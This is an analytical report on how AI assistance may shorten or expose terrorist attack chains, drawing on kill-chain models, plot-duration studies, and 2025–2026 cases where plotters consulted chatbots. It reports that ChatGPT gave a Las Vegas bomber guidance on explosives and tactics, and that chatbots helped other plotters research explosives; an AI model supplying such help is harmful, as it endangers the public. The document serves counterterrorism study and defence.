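# Does AI assistance shorten the time in which an attack can be stopped?

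## Why an attack that takes several steps can be stopped

An attack chain is the sequence of steps between deciding to cause harm and causing it. Someone who means to bomb a building, release a pathogen or break into a company's network usually has to learn things, obtain things and talk to people first, and others can notice some of these steps.

The steps vary by type of attack, but a generic chain has five. First, a person or group decides to do harm and may tell others, which threat researchers call leakage. Second, the attacker works out what to do and how. Third, many attackers look for helpers with money, skills or access that they lack. Fourth, they acquire the means to carry out the attack. Fifth, they move towards the target, on foot or over a network.

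An interception point is a step at which a particular person, company or authority could notice the attack and act. The interception window is the time between the first step others could notice and the harm. It is usually shorter than the plot, because others can't notice a decision that the attacker keeps private. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) estimates that plots lasted an average of 270 days from the initial decision to the attack or arrest. The window in those cases would have opened some time after the decision.

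A plotter can ask a chatbot or another general-purpose AI system for an explanation that might once have taken weeks of reading or a conversation with somebody who knew the subject. Defenders may then have less time to stop the attack, or fewer people may hear of the plot. But the company that runs the system may have a record of the request.

### The cyber kill chain

The best-known account of an attack as a chain comes from computer security. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three employees of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a network intrusion into seven stages, now generally known as the cyber kill chain. The phrase comes from US military targeting doctrine, which divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps are called a chain because a failure at any point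 interrupts the whole process. The military used the idea to plan attacks, and Hutchins and colleagues adapted it to stop them. Others had already taken this approach. Researchers had mapped the chain behind improvised bombs, from funding to detonation, and the US Army had described terrorist planning as a cycle of seven steps.

The stages of an intrusion are:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruder researches and selects targets.
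2. **Weaponization.** The intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, through a flaw in the software or a mistake by the user.
5. **Installation.** The intruder plants software that keeps a way in open.
6. **Command and control.** The infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now steer it.
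7. **Actions on objectives.** The intruder does what the intrusion was for, typically stealing data.

The intruder has to get through all seven steps, and so, in the paper's words, "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary." That is true of a single attempt. Over many attempts, an old saying in the trade can also be true, that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version of this saying as a reason to worry about releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten, each independent of the others, will let at least one of ten through about 65% of the time. The value of stopping one attempt therefore depends a good deal on how easily the attacker can try again. An intruder can send another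 email the next morning, while a person arrested for plotting a bombing is unlikely to try again soon.

Hutchins and colleagues offer as evidence a case in which this happened. Lockheed Martin's incident response team caught three attempts by the same adversary, on 3, 4 and 23 March 2009. The first two used a software flaw that the maker had announced but not yet fixed. The third used a flaw unknown to both the maker and the defenders. The team still stopped it because, apart from the exploitation stage, the intruder reused much of the chain that the team had studied after the earlier attempts. On this view, repeating steps hurts the attacker as long as the defenders learn from each attempt faster than the attacker adapts. This is only one case, though, and the defenders chose to publish it after they had stopped the attacks.

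How early the defender detects an attack also matters. A defender who first notices an intruder at command and control has to assume that the five earlier stages succeeded. Hutchins and colleagues objected that conventional incident response started after exploitation, when the intruder was already inside, and they wanted defenders to detect attacks nearer the start of the chain. They also wanted defenders to work out what a blocked attempt would have done next, since the same tools might arrive later by another route.

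Zhang points out that schemes like this one are limited because analysts build them from the observed behaviour of past attackers. A chain drawn from past intrusions or bomb plots therefore includes the steps that those attackers needed. An attacker with new kinds of help might not need them all.

### What help from AI can change

Such help is usually called uplift, meaning what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with the internet and other ordinary tools. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time provides no uplift, even if the subject is alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to an AI model, restricting a similar group to ordinary tools, and comparing how both do on the same task. Zhang notes that the result can change with the choice of participants, the time they have and the task. It also depends on which attacker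 the researchers have in mind. One of Zhang's invented profiles is a trained scientist acting alone, who already has the relevant knowledge and might use AI mostly for planning. Another is a small criminal group that would use AI to fill gaps in its members' knowledge.

Several companies released AI models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

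An uplift trial measures how well people perform a task, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would have noticed them while they were doing it. That depends on how the AI affects the attack's chain of steps, and there are three possibilities.

A step may get faster. The attacker still has to learn, say, but needs days for it where others needed weeks.

AI assistance may make a step or an accomplice unnecessary. If a chatbot can translate, write code or explain a technical subject, the attacker may not have to ask for help from someone who might refuse, tell others or go to the police.

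Using AI may also leave a new trace. A conversation with a commercial chatbot passes through a company's computers, and the company may be able to read it, close the account or alert the authorities. This does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot see how people use them.

Writers on terrorism often treat the first two possibilities as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that AI lets individuals and small groups do things that used to take more people, expertise, time and money. But saving time and needing fewer people have different effects on the chance of catching a plotter, as the arithmetic below shows. The brief also argues that AI can replace only some of what attackers need. Advanced operations require trust, coordination,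 funding and practical experience, which a chatbot doesn't supply, and untrained people frequently fail when they try to carry out an attack. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is more sceptical. It argues that terrorists have been able to research targets from a laptop for years, and that cases so far show AI making this work more efficient without adding a new capability. In the terms used here, AI has made a step faster. The article also suggests that AI use could leave a new trace, since it "may provide advance warning or evidence." A trace works as a warning only if someone able to act sees it before the attack. Jaswant Singh Chail discussed with a chatbot companion a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth before his arrest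 at Windsor Castle, with a crossbow, on Christmas Day 2021. The conversations became evidence of his intent.

### The chance of interception

A small calculation shows why it matters which of these things AI does. Call the chance per day that someone able to act notices an attacker at a given step the detection rate of that step. With a rate of 0.01, the attacker has a 99% chance of getting through one day unnoticed. The chance of getting through thirty such days is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 74%, and the exponential function gives practically the same answer: exp(−0.01 × 30) = 0.74. To complete the attack, the attacker has to get through every step, so the chances for the separate steps multiply, which means that the exponents add up:

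**chance of interception = 1 − exp(−sum of detection rate × days at each step)**

Each step contributes exposure equal to its rate multiplied by the number of days it takes. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the example starts with the learning step because a private decision exposes nobody.

| Step | Days | Detection rate per day | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
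| Finding a helper | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Acquiring means | 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Approach | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Whole chain | 115 | | 0.92 |

An exposure of 0.92 gives a 60% chance of interception. Now let AI change the chain in different ways.

| What changes | Days | Exposure | Chance of interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 115 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Learning takes 6 days | 61 | 0.81 | 56% |
| The attacker needs no helper | 85 | 0.62 | 46% |
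| Both | 31 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Learning takes 6 days, with a monitor on the chats | 61 | 1.11 | 67% |
| Both, with a monitor on the chats | 31 | 0.81 | 56% |

Cutting learning from 60 days to 6 nearly halves the length of the plot but lowers the chance of interception by only about four percentage points. Learning takes up more than half of the days in this example but accounts for only 13% of the exposure, because hardly anyone can see it. Doing without the helper saves 30 days rather than 54, but lowers the chance of interception more than three times as much.

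The last two rows add a monitor, meaning a person or system that watches an interception point and can raise an alarm. Suppose the attacker does the six days of learning with a chatbot, and the company behind it has a 0.05 chance per day of noticing. Over six days, that adds up to an exposure of 0.30, as much as the whole helper step. An attacker who still needed a helper would be worse off than before AI, while one who no longer needed a helper would be slightly better off, with a 56% chance of being intercepted instead of the original 60%.

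These results depend on the detection rates. If learning were as likely to be noticed as looking for a helper, at a rate of 0.01 a day, the chance of interception would start at 75%, and cutting learning to 6 days would lower it to 58%. Speeding up a step greatly reduces the chance of interception when the attacker would have been relatively easy to notice during the days saved.

The formula is a simpler relative of the model that *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) uses to study undercover agents. The model treats plots like customers waiting in a queue, except that the agents have to find them first. Each plot continues until it is either completed or discovered. In the book's hypothetical example, 100 new plots begin each year, each takes a year on average to complete, and about half of the 30 agents are busy with plots they have already found. The other half discover any given plot at a rate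 of 1.5 a year, compared with a completion rate of 1 a year, so they discover 1.5 out of every 2.5 plots before completion, which is also 60%, by coincidence.

Three assumptions hold the formula up, and each is only roughly true.

This argument assumes that the detection rate at each step is constant, so an attacker who takes longer is more likely to be exposed. But some acts expose an attacker at once. A supplier who reports a suspicious order will do so whether the buyer spent a day or a month preparing it. If all detection worked like that, speeding up the plot would not help the attacker, and only skipping the act would. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) assumes that the risk of detection rises and falls in proportion to the risk of attack. The share of plots detected then depends on the ratio between the two risks, not on how long the plot takes.

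The example also assumes that the steps come one after another, each with a fixed length. Real attackers do two things at once, or fail to obtain something and go back to learning. Kaplan found that the durations of actual plots fitted a curve for two random stages in a row, which mildly supports the idea of successive stages. But if each step in the example lasted a random time with the same average, following the exponential pattern that Kaplan's queueing model uses for whole plots, the chance of interception would fall from 60% to 55%. It would fall because quick plots reduce the chance more than slow plots raise it.

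The remaining assumption is that detection at one step is independent of detection at the others. In practice, a tip at one step makes people look harder at the next, which helps the defenders. Differences between attackers help the attackers, because a person who is discreet about one step is probably discreet about all of them. In an extreme case, half of all attackers would leave no noticeable signs and the other half would be twice as exposed as in the table. The average exposure would still be 0.92, and defenders would catch 42% of all attackers.

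The formula counts an accomplice only as someone who might give the plot away, but accomplices also help plots succeed. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes*, found that plots in the United States with shorter planning and fewer preparatory acts were more likely to succeed, and so were plots with more people. In preliminary figures from START, the University of Maryland terrorism research consortium that published the work, half of the plots with one participant succeeded, compared with 60% of those with two or three and 73% of those with four or more. A lone attacker with a chatbot may therefore be harder to catch than a group but more likely to fail, unless the chatbot provides what the missing accomplice would have. The 46% in the table concerns only whether the plot is caught.

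Attackers can also change their plans. *Analysis of a Strategic Terror Organization* (Feinstein and Kaplan, 2010) models a group that chooses between quick attacks, which need few resources to set up, and longer-planned ones, which need many. If AI reduces the resources needed for setup, some attackers may use what they save to attempt something more ambitious, so their plots would not necessarily get shorter.

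### Time to act on a warning

Kaplan's queueing model and the calculation above also share the simplifying assumption that defenders stop every plot they detect before the attack happens. People who guard nuclear sites cannot plan on that basis. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a teaching text for them, sets out a principle of timely detection. The guards need time to receive an alarm, assess it, pass it on and reach the intruder. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path at which this response time is still shorter than the time the intruder needs to finish. When analysts work out the probability of interrupting an intruder, they count only detections up to that point.

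At a nuclear site, the response force is already on duty and waiting for an alarm. With a plot, somebody has to read the signal, judge whether it is serious and pass it to a person with the power to act. That person then has to find the plotter and have grounds to intervene. If all this takes ten days, detections in the last ten days of the plot come too late. In the original invented example, those days cover the approach and the last quarter of the time spent acquiring the means, and the chance of interception falls from 60% to 51%. If it takes 25 days, only detections during learning and the search for a helper come early enough, and the chance falls to 34%.

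The effect of speeding up a plot depends on how long defenders need to respond. Shortening a step before the signal doesn't change how much time they have after it, but shortening acquisition or the approach leaves them less. Removing the helper has a similar effect because it eliminates the most visible early step. In the table's 31-day plot, AI has both shortened learning and replaced the helper. If defenders need 25 days to respond, only detections during the six days of learning come early enough, and the chance of interception is about 1%. Adding the chat monitor raises it to 27% because the monitor can detect the plot while there is still time to respond.

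More signals, however, can slow the response. In *Counterterror intelligence operations and terror attacks*, Feinstein and Kaplan (2011) model an agency that has to divide its resources between collecting information and analysing it. Queues form when the agency collects more than it can analyse, and Feinstein and Kaplan judged that American agencies were collecting too much. In the fuller version of Kaplan's queueing model, false alarms also reduce the number of real plots that defenders intercept, because agents pursuing a fake plot are not available to find a real one.

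In the invented example of the 61-day plot, suppose learning is cut to six days, a helper is still needed, and defenders respond in ten days. They have a 46% chance of stopping the plot in time, which rises to 60% with a monitor on the chats. But if the monitor also flags so many harmless users that reviewing and acting on a warning takes 25 days, the chance falls back to 46%.

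## How long terrorist plots took before chatbots, and what gave them away

The example above used invented durations and detection rates. Nobody can observe detection rates directly, but researchers have recorded how long real plotters prepared, whom they told and what first alerted the police to them. These studies include no plots after 2016, so the results show what attackers did without chatbots.

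### Planning times

Much of what researchers know about planning times in the United States comes from the American Terrorism Study, a database that the criminologist Brent Smith and colleagues built from federal prosecutions since 1980. Their early estimates depended on which event they counted as the start of planning. *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2006) found that planning for a particular attack began two to three months before it, on average. But a group's first known planning meeting took place an average of 1,205 days, more than three years, before the attack.

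Planning time also varied by type of group. Writing for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, Smith reported in 2008 that international terrorists had planned for 92 days on average and environmental extremists for 14. The 92-day average covers only ten incidents, and Smith warned that a few very long plots can distort such figures.

Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, extended the data to October 2016. They measured the time from the plotters' known preparations to the attack or its planned date. The median was 108 days, but the mean was 310 because some plots lasted for years. About a quarter of plots took 20 days or less, and about a quarter took more than 285.

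Half of the environmental plots fell into the shortest group. Among plots associated with al-Qaeda, 76% took at least 96 days, while 81% of plots by Islamic State followers took 95 days or less. Jihadi plots in the United States had therefore become much shorter before chatbots existed. Anyone who compares plots from 2025 with an average for the whole period could mistake that earlier change for an effect of AI.

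Kaplan's average of 270 days for jihadi plots is counted from an earlier point, the decision to attack. Court files usually have no date for that decision unless the plotter wrote it down or confessed it later. A researcher who instead counts from the first known purchase or meeting will miss any weeks of private reading before it, and reading is the part a chatbot seems most likely to shorten.

Zhang uses the same database to suggest how much time AI evaluators should assume an attacker has. Zhang reports that 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates, but these are court cases, and one plot can produce several. The database contained 563 incidents, so Smith and colleagues had dates for nearly half of the incidents.

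Zhang also reports that about 5% of cases involved less than a day of planning and that one in five took no more than ten days. These figures match percentages in the original study by Smith and colleagues, but those are percentages of preparatory acts, not plots. Of the acts that Smith and colleagues could date, 5% took place on the day of the incident and 20% in the last ten days. If a plotter prepared for a year and loaded a car on the final morning, loading the car would count toward the 5%.

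Zhang gives the middle half of planning times as 20 to about 95 days, but the original quartiles are 20 and 285 days. An evaluator testing an AI model who gave participants three months would therefore match or exceed the planning time of only about half of the plots, not the three-quarters that Zhang's range implies.

### When the preparations took place

The dates of individual acts help show how much warning each kind of preparation might give. The shares below come from Smith and colleagues' figures for all group types combined.

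| Preparatory act | Dated acts | More than six months before | In the last 30 days | In the last ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 94 | 51% | 19% | 15% |
| Acquiring expertise | 168 | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| Surveillance of the target | 201 | 26% | 42% | 25% |
| Acquiring materials | 676 | 27% | 44% | 23% |
| All preparatory acts | 2,118 | 33% | 36% | 20% |

Recruitment came earliest, a median of 225 days before the incident, and surveillance came latest, a median of 43 days before. An attacker who no longer needs to recruit anyone therefore removes the signal that would have given defenders the most time. If defenders need ten days to respond to a signal, a fifth of all the preparatory acts happened too late to be useful. In environmental plots, which had a burst of activity at the end, half of them did.

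Plotters also acquired expertise early, often by researching online. Acquiring expertise accounts for only about 7% of the acts of the ten most common types. Most of the plotters' reading probably never reached a court file, so the low share is a poor measure of how much time they spent on it.

Smith and colleagues also compared planning time with outcome, counting a plot as failed if it went wrong on its own or the police stopped it. Of the plots that took 20 days or less, 24% failed, compared with 51% of those that took 21 to 95 days. The failure rate hardly rose after that, to 52% for plots that took 96 to 285 days and 53% for longer ones.

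This pattern doesn't fit a constant daily risk, which the interception formula assumes for each step. If 58 days is typical of the second group and 190 days of the third, a daily risk high enough to make 51% of the 58-day plots fail would make about 90% of the 190-day plots fail. Perhaps people who plan for longer are more careful, or long plots include months when nothing noticeable happens.

The number of known preparatory acts was more strongly related to failure than time was. Plots with two acts or fewer failed 32% of the time, and those with six or more failed 72% of the time. Early detection may explain some of this difference, because agents who are watching a plot record more of what the plotters do. Still, the pattern is consistent with plotters running a risk each time they did something visible and little risk in between.

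The plots that took less than three weeks were mostly simple ones, so they don't show that every plot would be safer for the attacker if planned that quickly. Nearly half of the least sophisticated attacks took 20 days or less to plan, compared with 6% of the most sophisticated. Islamic State followers planned quickly and failed in 75% of cases, as often as al-Qaeda's followers, who took much longer.

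### The first clue

Planning times show how long defenders had to stop a plot, but not how they discovered it. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2010) looked for the first clue in every publicly known plot against American targets from 1999 to 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. Of the 86 plots it found, the authorities stopped 68 and the plotters carried out 18, including some that misfired.

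| First clue in the 68 foiled plots | Plots |
|---|---|
| A link to known suspects or earlier terrorist activity | 17 |
| A tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 |
| The plotter approached an undercover agent or informant | 12 |
| An investigation of some other crime | 12 |
| A report of suspicious activity | 10 |
| The plotter looked for recruits or a group online | 3 |
| A direct threat to the target | 2 |

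In 15 of the 68 plots, or 22%, plotters gave themselves away by looking for help or for a group to join. Members of the public reported another 12, and Strom and colleagues count a plotter's own associates as members of the public unless they were already informants. Accomplices and would-be accomplices were a major source of detection. The 17 plots with links to known suspects or earlier activity probably include more such cases, since many of those links are contacts between people.

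Purchases and stockpiles were never the first clue. Investigators often found weapons or bomb components, but only after something else had led them to search. Strom and colleagues leave open the question of why no report of a stockpile had led directly to a foiled plot. This evidence suggests that the invented example gave too much weight to acquiring the means, which exposed its plotter more than any other step. Some real plotters did expose themselves while trying to obtain weapons, but by asking an informant for help.

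Reports of someone watching a target were also rare, with one case among the 68, although police had given this behaviour a great deal of attention. Ordinary police work uncovered 12 plots, six through investigations of crimes that often accompany terrorism, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and six through unrelated matters such as traffic stops and parole violations.

Only three of the foiled plots turned into full investigations because agencies "connected the dots" by finding faint patterns across large databases, a popular idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 31 cases the first clue was enough by itself, and in the other 34 somebody had to follow it up with a search, an interview or surveillance. Dahl's separate review of unsuccessful attacks, *The Plots that Failed* (2011), similarly found that most plots failed because domestic agencies obtained precise information about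 a particular group and its plan, not because a skilled analyst pieced together subtle hints.

Both studies relied heavily on information governments had made public, and governments are more likely to publicise an informant than an intercepted phone call. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they undercounted the work of intelligence agencies.

### Groups and people acting alone

If other people are such a common source of clues, a person acting alone should get further than a group. Lone plotters did get further in Strom and colleagues' data, carrying out nearly 30% of their plots, compared with 16% for groups. According to the research organisation CNA (2025), the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone actors were the most lethal domestic extremist threat and would stay hard to police because they can radicalise independently and get weapons easily.

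Smith and colleagues expected the same result, but their later data confirmed the preliminary START figures, in which larger groups did better. They suggest that a group can spread its preparations over several people, so no single member does enough to attract attention.

The two studies may disagree largely because they counted different attacks. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 small attacks on property, most of them by animal rights and environmental groups. The authorities had stopped none of these. Smith and colleagues included environmental attacks, of which 88% involved more than one person and 78% succeeded. By contrast, lone plotters were behind 63% of the al-Qaeda-related plots, and 75% of all al-Qaeda-related plots failed. Including environmental attacks therefore makes groups look more successful, whether or not having accomplices helps, because environmental attackers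 tend to work in groups and burn empty buildings.

Strom and colleagues' results are more relevant to attacks meant to kill, but they are based on only 18 completed plots, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison a good deal.

### Whom lone attackers told

When someone plots an attack alone, other people often know something about it. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 82% of cases, other people knew of the grievance behind the plot, and in 64%, the plotter had told family or friends that they intended to do something.

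In the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019), an FBI study of 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, leakage looks more or less common depending on what is counted. Bystanders had expressed concern about the offender's behaviour in every case, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, a summary for water companies. At least one other person knew about the offender's research, planning or preparation in only 25% of cases.

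Part of the gap between 64% and 25% arises because the studies asked different questions, and a friend can hear that somebody wants to attack without learning of any plan. The choice of cases also matters. Gill and colleagues included people whom the police had arrested before they could attack, while the FBI studied only attacks that took place. A plotter whose brother called the police in time would not be among the FBI's 52, so its study probably understates how often lone plotters let someone know.

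People who attack schools, workplaces and other public places, often without a political aim, show a similar pattern. A 2018 FBI study covered 63 active shooters in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Of those whose planning time the FBI could establish, 77% had planned for a week or more. The study also found that 56% of the shooters had disclosed their intent to somebody, and that in 41% of cases somebody had reported worrying behaviour to the police. More often, people spoke to the future shooter directly or did nothing.

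The audience for leakage also varies with ideology. RUSI (2016), a British defence and security think tank, found that 45% of leakage by religiously inspired lone attackers was to friends or family. For right-wing attackers, 18% was to friends or family and 41% was on the internet, in extremist forums or on their own social media pages. A worried parent may know whom to call, but a reader of an extremist forum may approve of the threat or see so many like it that none stands out.

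So leakage is common enough to be useful, but much of it is anger or changed behaviour that never turns into violence. None of these studies compared attackers with similar people who said alarming things and then did nothing. Without that comparison, we can't use a figure such as 64%, the share of plotters who talked, to estimate how many people who say alarming things are plotting an attack.

### Plots that the records miss

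No database includes plotters who gave up without anyone noticing or who are still planning. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that several of the most widely available public terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks, which makes it hard to learn what stopped them. The American Terrorism Study includes foiled plots, but only those that led to a federal prosecution. Smith and colleagues could date only two-thirds of the preparatory acts they identified.

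These gaps affect the most quotable number in *Building on Clues*, that American authorities were stopping about 80% of plots (68 of 86). The true share would be higher if it included plots foiled in secret, and lower if it left out plots that would have collapsed without any help from the police. Strom and colleagues excluded hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal, but they could not know which of the remaining plotters would have gone through with an attack. If only half of the 68 foiled plots would have led to attacks, the authorities stopped 34 of 52 real attacks, or 65%.

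The 80% is an average over people who confided in an informant in the first week and people who told nobody, so it isn't the chance that a particular future attacker's plot would be intercepted, with or without AI.

### Warnings before completed attacks

Strom and colleagues found an earlier clue that could have exposed the plot in 7 of the 18 attacks that plotters carried out. In four, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the shootings at Fort Hood in 2009, someone had relevant information but did not fully pursue it or pass it on. In the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Warnings also failed to stop two attacks outside the United States, one by a large organisation and the other by a man working alone.

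### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had far more money, people and time than most terrorists. Zhang puts the cost of its nerve-gas programme at roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Aum also had trained scientists and thousands of followers, any of whom might have exposed the programme.

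In November 1989, members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who wanted their relatives back from the movement, along with his wife and baby son. Someone had dropped an Aum badge in the family's home. A few months later, one of the killers anonymously wrote to tell the authorities where to find the child's body. The police searched, found nothing and did not pursue the case against Aum. They recovered the bodies in September 1995.

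Other warning signs followed. In the summer of 1993, people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, which scientists later traced to a failed biological attack. In June 1994, Aum released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the victims. By the end of that year, police scientists had found chemical traces of nerve-gas production in soil near Aum's main compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995.

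The police eventually prepared a large raid for 22 March. Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum's subway attack came more than five years after the Sakamoto murders and almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack. Neighbours, a participant in the murders and police scientists all noticed something, but no one police force had a clear duty to act. The murders, the Matsumoto attack and Aum's compound came under police forces in three different prefectures. Officers were also wary of moving against a registered religious body, and Japan had no specific law against making nerve gas until April 1995. Adding up daily chances of detection over such a long period would make interception look nearly certain, because it leaves out these obstacles to acting on what was detected.

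Aum also complicates the idea that having accomplices makes a plot easier to detect. The group killed people who tried to leave or whom it suspected of disloyalty, and fear kept others quiet. In the United States in 1984, members of the Order, a white supremacist group, similarly murdered one of their own, Walter West, for talking too much to outsiders. Smith and colleagues recorded the murder but left it out of their analysis because it was not preparation for a particular attack. Larger groups are more exposed to detection, but the risk surely does not grow in proportion to their size.

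### Anders Breivik

Anders Breivik had no accomplices who could give the plot away. On 22 July 2011 he set off a bomb in Oslo's government quarter, killing eight people, and then killed 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reported in August 2012. According to Paul Gill's book *Lone-Actor Terrorists*, the commission acknowledged that people had underestimated how much devastation a lone attacker could cause.

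Months before the attack, Breivik made a small purchase from a company in Poland. Norway's customs service was taking part in an international operation to watch for purchases that might be useful to bomb-makers. Because of the purchase, it included his name on a list it sent to the Police Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. The security service did not follow up the entry before he attacked.

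The entry was one name among dozens, attached to a cheap and legal purchase by a man with no record of political violence, though with hindsight it looks like a missed chance to prevent 77 deaths. The Commission concluded that the security service could have become aware of Breivik before the attack if it had worked better and looked more widely, but found no grounds for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attack. Even if officers had noticed the name, they would have needed a reason to visit and would have had to recognise what they saw.

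In the FBI's lone-offender study, 96% of attackers had produced writings or videos for others to see, according to WaterISAC. Breivik's case also shows why that figure is less encouraging than it sounds. He emailed his document of about 1,500 pages to roughly a thousand people only a little over an hour before the bomb went off. It would count as writing for others to see, but it came too late for a recipient to read it, understand it and get the police to act.

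A much more specific warning came minutes after the explosion. A passer-by phoned the police, described an armed man in what looked like a police uniform, and gave the registration number of the car he had driven away in. Someone in the control room passed the information on in a handwritten note, and about twenty minutes passed before an officer called the witness back. By then Breivik was driving to Utøya, where he began shooting almost two hours after the bomb. The Commission concluded that the police could have stopped him earlier that day.

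## Plots of 2025 and 2026 in which a chatbot was used

The studies of planning times and first clues cover only the period before chatbots were in common use. Since January 2025, police and prosecutors in several countries have reported that an attacker or a suspect consulted one. Their reports give some idea of what plotters asked AI to do and, in a few cases, when, but much less of what they would have done without it.

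### Counting the plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, collected such cases from Europe and North America in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on 28 October 2026. The study covers operational use, meaning help with an attack itself, and excludes people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda.

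ICCT has identified "at least eleven" plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025. It also analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support, but it gives no starting date for that total, so a plot from before 2025 could account for the difference. Either way, ICCT found about a dozen plots in a little under two years.

ICCT's eleven plots are a small share of known terrorism. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 violent attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025. European Union countries reported 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks that year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Even if all eleven plots had taken place in those two areas in 2025, they would make up about 9% of the combined total. The true share may well be higher, because a chatbot's role becomes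 known only if investigators search a plotter's devices or accounts and make their findings public.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), a second collection of cases, describes plotters who used AI to learn, to picture the planned attack and to refine their tactics in conversation. It also reports a notable rise in such cases during the year.

Some rise in plots involving chatbots was likely whether or not AI helps plotters. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, draw on a theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Chatbots are all of these, so plotters would probably use them even if they were only slightly more convenient than search engines, as many other people do.

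The count also depends on what a researcher treats as AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the New Orleans truck attack of 1 January 2025 among the cases that Broekaert and Webber document. Broekaert and Clarke say the attacker used smart glasses for reconnaissance, which is a different kind of help from advice.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

On the same day as the New Orleans attack, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people and did little damage to the hotel. Police announced six days later that he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, while preparing. He asked it for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe)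 shooting!’*.

The authorities had little else to notice. The sheriff said that Livelsberger had no criminal record and had not come to the attention of the police or the FBI, and investigators believed that he had acted alone.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, the chatbot mostly replaced a web search. It may still have saved him some time, but how much is hard to guess because he may have already known part of the answer from his military training.

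Livelsberger asked his questions in the days before the explosion, so OpenAI would have had only those days to notice them, judge them serious and alert the police. Defenders who needed ten days to respond, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would probably have been too late.

### Palm Springs, May 2025

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) notes that Bartkus had used a chatbot to research explosives.

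Bartkus also had human help, according to federal prosecutors. In June 2025 they charged a man from Washington state with supplying materials for the bomb. They alleged that the man had stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks early that year and that the two had experimented there. The man died in custody later in June, so no court tested the allegations.

If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus still relied on an accomplice to supply materials and join him in the practical work, even though he could ask the chatbot questions at any hour. That fits CSIS's argument that AI can replace only some of what attackers need.

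Prosecutors said that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives three days before his visitor arrived, nearly four months before the bombing. If the company had noticed those questions and reported them, the police could have had far more time than in Las Vegas. In the older American cases, too, plotters tended to acquire expertise early.

The Palm Springs plot could therefore have been discovered in both old and new ways. Another person allegedly knew enough to be useful to the police, materials changed hands, and a technology company had a record of the research. None of these led the police to Bartkus before the attack.

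### Montreal, August 2026

On 21 August 2026, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police arrested a minor in Montreal. The RCMP's *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026) alleges that he was planning an attack at a school, used AI in the potential planning and posted threatening messages. The investigation began a few weeks earlier, after the FBI shared intelligence with the Canadian police.

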